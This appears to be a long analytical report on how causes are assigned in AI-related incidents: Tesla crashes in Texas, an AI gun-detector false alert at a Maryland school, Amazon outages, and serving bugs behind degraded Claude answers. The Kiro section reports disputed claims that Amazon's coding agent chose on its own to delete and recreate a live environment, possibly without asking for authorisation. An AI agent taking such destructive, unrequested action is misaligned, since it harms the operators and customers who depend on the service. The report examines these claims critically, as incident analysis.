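The NTSB's record suggests that it does not simply prefer to blame drivers, even drunk ones, and that it will criticise a car's software if the software was in use. In a report on crashes involving Ford cars, the NTSB (2026) listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues, but also deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its partial automation and the lack of federal rules on recording data.

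### How far the correction travelled

The final report came out almost 22 months after the crash. National and specialist outlets covered it, but we don't know how many readers of the first story saw the correction. Some of the coverage went too far in Tesla's favor. Electrek called Tesla "fully vindicated", which is fair regarding Autopilot's part in this crash but leaves out the unanswered question about the doors.

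Outlets handled their original stories differently. Newser placed an update above its 2021 text, so readers see the NTSB's conclusion first. WTVD's page still carried the Autopilot headline in September 2026, with no correction.

The incident databases did no better than WTVD. In April 2026, the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* still stated that the car was on adaptive cruise control, and the description repeated the claim, qualified by "reportedly". The wording matches Forbes's interpretation of Moravy's remark and may have come from it. All nine reports attached to the entry date from 2021, and none is from the NTSB.

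The entry's automated MIT labels list "human" as the main cause, which matches the NTSB's finding. But the crash is also labeled "overreliance and unsafe use", even though the driver never used Autopilot and so could not have relied on it too much. A researcher using these labels to count cases of overreliance would wrongly include this one. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the editors should now reconsider whether the crash belongs in the database.

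Something similar happened in the same county on 19 June 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that an automated driving system had been on. The Next Web attributed this claim to him in the body of its story, but its summary stated as fact that the car was "on Autopilot".

Tesla released its own data four days after the crash, and the NTSB's preliminary report later matched it, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Fortune (2026) contrasted this finding with what the driver had told police. By then, prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter.

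The OECD's monitor recorded the crash the day after it happened. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) begins with a car "reportedly" in Autopilot mode. The explanation of why the event counts as an incident omits "reportedly" and describes the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". The entry was unchanged in November 2026, four months after the NTSB's report, as one would expect given that the monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days.

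The Katy crash is less clear-cut than the Spring crash because the software was in use during that trip. It may still belong in the OECD's monitor, with a different description. Rewriting the entry as a purely human failure would be premature, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

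## The false gun alert at Kenwood High School, 2025

The software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was on and made a mistake, unlike the software officials blamed for the Spring crash, which was off. Staff caught the mistake, but armed police still arrived because of it 17 minutes later.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI camera system flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as possibly holding a gun. He was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice, and the object was a bag of Doritos. Police officers ordered him to the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed him and searched him.

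### From the alert to the search

The software, Gun Detect, comes from a Virginia company called Omnilert and searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it to the school, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

The school district then makes its own check. As Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains, trained safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The district gives this timeline for the evening:

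- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a liaison from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

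Allen told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that he had finished the crisps and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police pulled up. He and his friends filed a lawsuit in November 2026, which *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises. According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, several of the eight officers had their guns out, and they handcuffed and searched all four boys. When they found nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." The responding officers had not seen the cancellation, although a member of their department had taken part in it.

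### Who blamed what

Early coverage focused on the AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* links to a Guardian story that opens by saying an AI system mistook the bag for a firearm and called the local police. Omnilert had sent its notification to some police staff, but the officers came because the principal and the school resource officer passed the alert on. Gizmodo's headline wrongly called the system a metal detector. The database's automated MIT labels list AI as the main cause.

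Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The district superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting staff, who then checked the alert. She resisted calls for a comprehensive evaluation. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*, the police department said its officers had acted proportionally given the information they had. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, stressed that Smith had contacted the school resource officer independently, after the safety office had ruled out a threat.

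The district was right that its safety staff did their job at 7:05. They caught the error, but the correction never reached the people who acted on the alert. According to the students' lawyers, in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the company's own trained reviewers had already looked at the alert, missed the error and forwarded it. The district allocates $560,000 a year for that monitoring service.

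Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points".

### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints that the district's AI was ineffective, and reported its findings in November 2025. It concluded that Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", according to the Baltimore Banner. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the item's reflectivity played a part.

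The headlines remain largely accurate despite this finding, because the item was a bag of crisps and the software flagged it as a gun. *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security*, in Campus Safety Magazine, reports that Omnilert's spokesperson had already blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The finding matters more for fixing the software. If a shiny object held at hip height can trigger an alert, training the model on pictures of crisp packets won't stop it from flagging a phone.

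The investigators also examined how the alert appeared on the principal's phone. She received a text message, followed its link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. They wrote that zooming in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation ...". The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

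Smith looked closely at the evidence, and that may be why she missed the correction. Her mistake was therefore unlike the automation complacency of the operator in Tempe. A safeguard that relies on human review needs a way to tell everyone else what the reviewer decided. Here, the decision was sent in a text message that competed for attention with a picture of an apparent gun.

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They recommended that the district:

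- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- train senior staff and police on the protocols twice a year.

The district accepted the recommendations and said the report "affirms the information we provided". That description is fair for the timeline, but the district's October statement promised reminders and better communication without mentioning the design of the messages or the missing training records.

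### What "worked as designed" leaves out

A gun detector gives each suspicious object a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more guns but also causes more false alerts.

One good reason to set the threshold low is that a missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alert should take a reviewer only a minute or two. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, aged 16. Omnilert's software was running at the school but issued no alert before the gunfire began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. The company says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading, so a lower threshold might not have helped in that case. Still, a company may sensibly accept many false alerts in exchange for fewer misses. If Omnilert did, the Kenwood alert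 was the kind of error its designers expected.

That defence depends on false alerts doing little harm, which is true only if cancelling an alert stops the police from coming. The district says that nobody takes further action on a cancelled alert, but at Kenwood people did, and armed officers arrived. Even if the detector worked as designed, the AI system in the wide sense, which includes its messages, procedures and staff, departed from its specification. That is a malfunction in the strictest of the three senses.

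A system can work as designed and still be badly designed. If the messages worked as Omnilert intended and a user could still miss a cancellation by zooming in, the design was at fault.

### What an alert is worth

Omnilert has sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1 per cent of those sent between November 2023 and November 2025 required staff to notify the police. In their lawsuit, the students present this as a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent, but Matthews points out that the Inspector General's finding was narrower. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and flagging a realistic toy pistol is useful even if nobody needs to call the police.

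The 1 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often the software misjudges an image. The software searches footage from more than 7,000 cameras, or 9,500 by the Inspector General's count, and almost none of that footage contains a gun. When guns are so rare, even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts, because it scans far more harmless objects, such as phones, than guns. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many harmless images the software searched and how many guns it missed, and a count of alerts includes neither number.

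The figures are more useful for deciding how to respond to an alert. The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. If that share held over the same two years, every 10,000 flags would have led to 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police. Sending armed officers in response to every alert before the district reviewed it would have been unnecessary more than 99 times in 100. An alert that has been cancelled is even weaker evidence of a gun.

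This makes it puzzling that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a firearm was present. If such scores were reliable and most forwarded alerts had similar scores, most alerts would have involved real guns, and the police would have been needed far more often. Either the Kenwood score was unusually high or the number is not a probability in the ordinary sense. The distinction matters to the company's defence, because a policy of over-alerting explains why the software would forward a doubtful image, but not why it would give a bag of crisps a score of 90 per cent.

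False alerts do less damage where people can check them easily. Neighbouring Baltimore City uses a different weapons detector at the entrances to its high schools, where staff can look inside a bag after an alert. In a pilot, according to the radio station WCBM, the detector processed about 14,000 entries each morning and raised an alert for about 30 per cent of them, mostly because of objects like glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. It found no guns in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next.

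Baltimore County police responded to another Omnilert alert on 7 November 2025, at Parkville High School. The school moved students, and officers found no threat, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If the district's reviewers validated that alert, everyone followed the procedure and police still went looking for a gun that was not there, which better handling of cancellations would not prevent.

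### Which changes would have prevented the search

The but-for test can be applied to each step between the software's mistake and the handcuffs.

| Factor | What might have been different | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It does not flag the object | No alert, so no police |
| Omnilert's reviewers | They dismiss the flag | No alert, so no police |
| Message design | The cancellation appears across the enlarged image | The principal probably does not report the alert |
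| Principal's decision | She waits until she reaches the safety office | She learns of the cancellation |
| After-hours procedure | The school resource officer or the precinct checks the alert's status | The police learn that it was cancelled |

The detector's causal role is the clearest. Nobody had reported Allen, and a person watching him eat crisps probably wouldn't have called the police. Although people can also mistake harmless objects for guns without AI, this particular search would almost certainly not have happened without the software, so the incident belongs in the AI Incident Database.

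The role of the message design is less certain, because the Inspector General found only that zooming in could hide a cancellation. Smith might have seen the cancellation and still trusted her own reading of the picture. But she had tried to contact safety staff, which suggests she wanted someone to confirm the threat and would have accepted their answer.

She is also the easiest person to blame. The district expects administrators to take concerns to the central office, and she went to the school resource officer instead. But she believed a student might have a gun, and if she had been right, waiting for an office she could not reach would have been dangerous. A procedure that depends on a principal doing nothing in that situation needs to make very clear when the danger is over.

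The school resource officer and the precinct could have made a simpler check. By 7:17 the alert was 13 minutes old, and the police liaison who had helped cancel it worked for the same department. During school hours, the officer might have been able to go and look. The students' lawyers recommend automatically logging every cancellation in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers confirm that an alert is still active before they send anyone. These measures would have worked even if Smith had made the same mistake.

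Allen said the police showed him the image and that "it looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert has declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge whether a careful look should have prevented the search.

The lawsuit accuses Omnilert of negligence, school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, and the police of an unlawful stop and search. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

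### The claim of racial bias

Allen and his three friends are Black. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, questioned whether racial bias had led Omnilert to flag Allen, and whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. AFRO reported that civil rights groups, including the Randallstown NAACP, called the incident a failure of leadership and systemic bias and asked for audits of the AI.

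The Inspector General had received complaints that the algorithm targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour, but concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software analyses only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. The district had made much the same argument, that alerts are based on "objects, not individuals", but Davis was not persuaded.

He had reason not to be, because a model can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input. This can happen, for example, if its training images included few dark-skinned hands or if an object's edges are harder to pick out against darker skin. The Inspector General's own account of the trigger also weakens the argument, because the position and angle of a hand are facts about a person as well as an object. None of this shows that the software is biased, but knowing what it is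 supposed to look at cannot rule bias out.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by photographing the same bag in the same pose and light, held by people with different skin tones, and comparing the software's scores over many sets of photos. They could also compare how often the software falsely flags students of different races in the district's own footage, allowing for how long each group spends on camera. Similar scores and rates would be much better evidence for the Inspector General's conclusion than a description of the software.

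Davis's question about the principal needs different evidence, because even if the detector were unbiased, people could respond to its alerts differently depending on a person's race. Researchers could show principals, reviewers and police officers matched images and ask which ones they would act on. The district's records would probably help little, because fewer than 1 per cent of a few thousand alerts led to calls to the police. That is at most a few dozen calls, too few to reveal anything but a very large racial difference.

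## The Amazon outage and the Kiro coding agent, 2025

One of Amazon's online services went down in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that an AI agent called Kiro had caused the outage, while Amazon blamed an employee. Only Amazon investigated, and it has not published its findings. At Kenwood, by contrast, an outside investigator could interview the principal and study the alert she had received.

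Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. Kiro can change software and servers itself instead of only suggesting changes. Amazon uses it internally and sells it to other companies.

### The two accounts

The newspaper published its story late on 19 February 2026. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings a service runs on. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable".

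Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the permissions that determine what an account can do). It said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

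Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also defended itself by calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

The accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Status |
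|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer went down in December | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Engineers were using an AI tool | Yes, Kiro | Yes, by coincidence | Agreed |
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief" | Amazon gives no figure |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes | No direct answer | Unresolved |
| The employee's permissions were too broad | Engineers let the agent act alone | Yes | Compatible |
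| Cause | An AI tool with too little supervision | User error, not AI | Disputed |
| A second event | At least two disruptions involving AI tools | None in AWS | Partly disputed |

The deletion matters most because it would show what Kiro contributed. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

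The second event involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event did happen, but in another part of Amazon.

### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon mainly argues that this kind of outage could also happen without AI, while its critics ask whether this particular outage would have happened without Kiro.

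Amazon is right that this kind of event can happen without AI. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand or with a badly written script. AWS had a much more serious outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. It lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services.

However, the argument confuses permission to delete something with the decision to delete it. Any developer tool with those permissions could have carried out the deletion, but most could not have chosen it. When a script deletes an environment, someone has written the command to do so. If the newspaper's sources are right, nobody gave Kiro that command, and it chose the deletion as a way to solve some other problem.

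Whether this outage would have happened without Kiro depends on what the engineer would have done instead. If she would have made a smaller repair, Kiro's choice was a cause. But she might have rebuilt the environment too, since engineers sometimes replace infrastructure instead of repairing it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the change as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, an AWS service for setting up infrastructure. If the engineer had planned to do that anyway, Kiro only carried out the mistake.

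The critics' answer is more likely, because it would be odd for an engineer to deliberately delete a live service to fix it. But their answer still depends on four anonymous sources, who may all have heard the story from the same colleague, and nobody has published the engineer's original instruction.

The misconfigured role also passes the but-for test, since narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. If the newspaper's account is accurate, the outage required both the role and Kiro's choice. Amazon's evidence of user error is therefore not evidence against AI as a cause.

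"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured role, because engineers at large companies usually don't set their own permissions. Amazon's phrase "broader than expected" suggests that someone else had expected the engineer's permissions to be narrower. Wrong permissions are an integration fault, so Amazon could call the cause "not AI" only if "AI" meant the model alone.

Broad permissions also do not explain what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. The request gives a person the chance to stop the tool from deleting an environment that its permissions allow it to delete. The engineer may have approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request carefully. She or someone else may have switched the requests off, or Kiro may have failed to make one. Approval by the engineer would support Amazon's account, while a failure by Kiro to ask would badly damage it.

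Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Amazon sells Kiro, and Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct the newspaper's coverage of a routine outage. Publishing one this time suggests that Amazon cares about its AI tools' reputation, but it is not evidence of what took Cost Explorer down. According to Engadget, Amazon had set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use Kiro weekly. Employees who resented that goal may have been more willing to blame the tool.

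### What the remedy implies

In the blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a developer asks why AWS needed to add systemic safeguards if one user had made an error. Adding safeguards is consistent with user error. Companies often respond to a person's mistake by changing the system, because people will make the same mistake again. The NTSB took the same approach in its recommendations after the Tempe crash.

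The peer review requirement is more informative because it addresses a weakness beyond the faulty role. One engineer, with or without an agent, could make a dangerous change to a live system without anyone else looking at it. If the role had been the whole problem, Amazon could have corrected it and checked other accounts for the same fault, and it may well have done so, since it mentions "numerous safeguards". By also requiring review, Amazon implicitly accepted that its procedures had been too weak. That puts some of the responsibility on the organisation, which neither "user error" nor "AI error" does.

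Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, and that such broad access probably needed peer review whether or not AI was involved. Her view supports Amazon's claim that access was the problem, but not its decision to attribute the problem to a user.

The remedy does not show whether Kiro made a bad choice, because a reviewer would be just as useful for catching a person's bad choice. But review matters more when an agent is involved, because an engineer who delegates a repair may not know that deletion is an option until it has happened, whereas one who types the deletion command has already thought of it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code. In it, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly,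 but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it to a project.

### Whether anyone was harmed

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) says that Kiro was "reportedly implicated" in the outage and includes Amazon's denial. This wording follows the database's rules well. The entry's claim that AWS customers were harmed is weaker, because the editors' current guide excludes outages without a documented consequence, such as a material financial loss.

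The documented consequence is that some customers could not look up their spending for 13 hours. Amazon says it received no inquiries about the interruption. Customers may have been annoyed without writing in, but none of the reports attached to the entry identifies a customer who lost money. The developer's blog post mentions lost productivity and possible compliance problems only in general terms. Amazon's figure of one region in 39 may understate the scale, because Quinn says Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China division. However, a larger number of inconvenienced customers would still not meet the rule.

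The editors created the entry in April 2026, six months before they published the current guide. Under that guide, they could reclassify it as an "issue", the category for harm that has not yet occurred. The event is worth recording somewhere, because an agent that can delete a billing tool might delete something more important next time.

The entry's five reports provide less evidence than five independent accounts would. Three are news stories that retell the Financial Times article, one is Amazon's rebuttal, and the fifth is the developer's blog post. That post states as fact that Kiro acted "without asking for permission first", although whether it asked is one of the main unknowns. The entry's automated MIT labels give AI as the main cause. The entry also lists Cost Explorer as an implicated AI system, but Cost Explorer was the service that went down.

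The OECD monitor's entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, classifies the event as an AI malfunction that harmed critical infrastructure, on the grounds that many businesses depend on cloud computing. They do, but the outage affected a tool for charting cloud bills, which few businesses need on a given day. The entry also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", whereas the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed them.

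### The second dispute, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. The longest lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

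Amazon responded with another public correction. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to have too broad an impact. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not say which.

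Amazon's description makes "unrelated to AI" hard to defend. The outdated wiki was a data fault, like the stale blood value in the triage case, and the AI tool based its advice on it. Without the tool, the engineer might have read the same page and made the same mistake, but she might also have noticed the date at the top or asked a colleague. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool did not simply copy the advice from the page. If so, she might never have found that advice by reading the page herself. Amazon's statement rules out only the claim that an AI tool wrote the faulty code.

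The newspaper's broader story has a different weakness, which is that AI was not clearly involved in every outage. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* describes internal documents that cover two of them. On 2 March, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders, and the documents named the AI assistant Q as a key contributor. On 5 March, orders in North America fell by 99 per cent and Amazon lost about 6.3 million of them. The documents traced that outage to a change deployed without the required documentation and approval, and the article does not mention AI in its account of it.

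If those figures are right, the AI-linked outage accounted for about 2 per cent of the orders lost in the two outages. Roytburg's headline, by contrast, attributes the site's crash to the AI's inaccurate advice. The 2 March outage is probably the one in which Amazon admits an AI tool was involved. It would also be a better candidate for the AI Incident Database than the Kiro outage, because its many lost orders are a documented financial consequence.

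The deleted reference to AI is suspicious but ambiguous. Someone may have removed it to protect the company's AI programme, or because a closer look at the incidents did not support it. Fortune (2026) also reports the deletion, but only the people who wrote the document could explain it.

The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports temporary restrictions on changes to about 335 critical systems, and according to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Both accounts can be true if the restrictions applied to every engineer. Such a rule would make sense after a week in which an unapproved change caused the largest outage.

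The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points. The OECD created the entry on 10 March, a day before Amazon published its statement.

### What evidence would settle it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a way to investigate cases like these. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts those causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation and include vague instructions, outdated information and access to more tools than the task requires. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as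 overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, making a bad decision or carrying out a sound one incorrectly. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The Kiro outage may have involved contextual, system and cognitive factors. The misconfigured role would be a contextual factor, any failure by the scaffolding to request authorisation would be a system factor, and the choice to delete a live environment would be a cognitive error in decision-making. An investigator using this scheme would need evidence that each factor contributed to the outage, but would not have to choose between "user error" and "AI error".

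The paper lists three kinds of records that provide such evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. For the Kiro incident, the most useful records would be these.

| Record | What would support Amazon | What would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's prompt | She asked Kiro to rebuild the environment | She asked for a small repair |
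| Authorisation log | She approved a clearly described deletion | Kiro made no request, or a misleading one |
| Kiro's reasoning and commands | It followed her plan | It chose deletion over safer repairs |
| History of the role's permissions | She had wrongly widened them herself | Amazon routinely gave agents such access |
| Kiro's version and settings | She had switched off a safeguard | The safeguard was on and did not work |

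A command log shows what Kiro did, but a model's written reasoning is less reliable because it does not always match the process that produced its actions. If Kiro wrote that it was deleting the environment because the engineer wanted a clean start, an investigator would still have to check the engineer's prompt.

An investigator could also rerun the incident, which would be the closest thing to a direct test of what would have happened without Kiro. With the same version of Kiro, the same settings and a copy of the environment, she could give it the original prompt 50 times and count how often it deleted the environment. She could then give the problem to engineers working without an agent. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 runs and none of the engineers did, it would be hard to believe that AI was involved only by coincidence. If most of the engineers also deleted and rebuilt it, Amazon's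 account would be much more plausible.

The records may not last long enough for that. The paper cites Anthropic, which by default keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days, and longer in some circumstances. The Financial Times published its story about nine weeks after the outage, so a company with a 30-day rule would have deleted the logs by then unless someone had decided to keep them. The paper recommends that companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation.

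Amazon was unusually well placed to keep these records, because it developed Kiro, used it and ran the service that went down. It also has an established internal process, called Correction of Error, for reviewing operational failures. But according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the outage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes this as a general problem with internal reviews, because developers have the best evidence but little incentive to publish their analysis, and no outsider checks it. The paper suggests that incident reports include redacted logs when the full logs are too sensitive. Here, a redacted prompt and the authorisation log would answer most of the open questions.

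Amazon has also made a claim about incident rates, which needs different evidence. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, an extract from an article in The Register, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". To check this, an outsider would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many incidents followed each kind, ideally for systems of similar importance. If AI tools contributed to 30 per cent of the changes and 30 per cent of the incidents, for example, Amazon would have a good case even if AI had caused some of the outages. The company has not released the data.

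## Software faults behind bad answers from Claude and Grok, 2025

Amazon never published its internal review of the Kiro outage, but Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published explanations when their chatbots went wrong in 2025. Both blamed software around the model. In September, Anthropic traced complaints about its chatbot, Claude, to three faults in the software that runs it. In July, xAI blamed a code change for a day of antisemitic posts by Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. Anthropic's explanation is easier to accept because the faults it found could have worsened any model's answers.

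### Three faults in Claude's servers

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality when demand is high. On 17 September, it published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which described three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Active | Models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 per cent of requests at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour |
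| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No figure |

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more requests.

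About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Because each person sends many messages, this could happen even if the share of requests misrouted was as low as 0.8 per cent. If every request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of having at least one go to the wrong server. In practice the chances were not independent, because follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the wrong server too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

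These percentages count requests that reached the wrong server. Anthropic did not say how many of the resulting answers were worse, or by how much.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

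The third fault affected how the software chose the next token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Separate software then discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent. If the software wrongly discards "Paris" before it picks, the user gets a less likely token, even though the model's probabilities were correct.

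Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token because steps in its calculation ran at different precision and could disagree about which token that was. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Anthropic had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the patch had also been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

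### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had just run and whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The overlap made the faults harder to diagnose, because each had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. No single cause would have explained all the complaints. Fixing one fault would not have stopped the complaints, so a correct diagnosis could have looked wrong. When Anthropic reversed the bad TPU setting on 2 September, the other two faults were still active.

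Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small trial deployments. These checks missed the problem, and Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault in the software that serves a capable model can therefore go unnoticed.

Small effects are also hard to see in a noisy test. Suppose that Claude usually gets 80 per cent on a test of 500 questions, and that misrouting ruins half of the answers it affects. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the score would fall by about a third of a point, while chance can easily move it by a point or two. In the worst hour, the score would have fallen by more than six points, but only a test running on the live servers at that time would have detected the drop. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

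Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Staff also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a change made that day to how traffic was routed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations and noted that unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code, seemed to be missing. A unit test could have checked directly whether the software kept the most probable token, so engineers wouldn't have had to infer this from the quality of Claude's answers. It might still have missed a bug that appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings.

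Anthropic's public account changed as its engineers learned more. On 9 September, Anthropic described two faults as resolved in its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), and said it was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added that one of the two faults had also affected Opus 3. The postmortem described three faults and said the routing fix had fully reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, a week after the notice had called that fault resolved.

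### xAI's explanation

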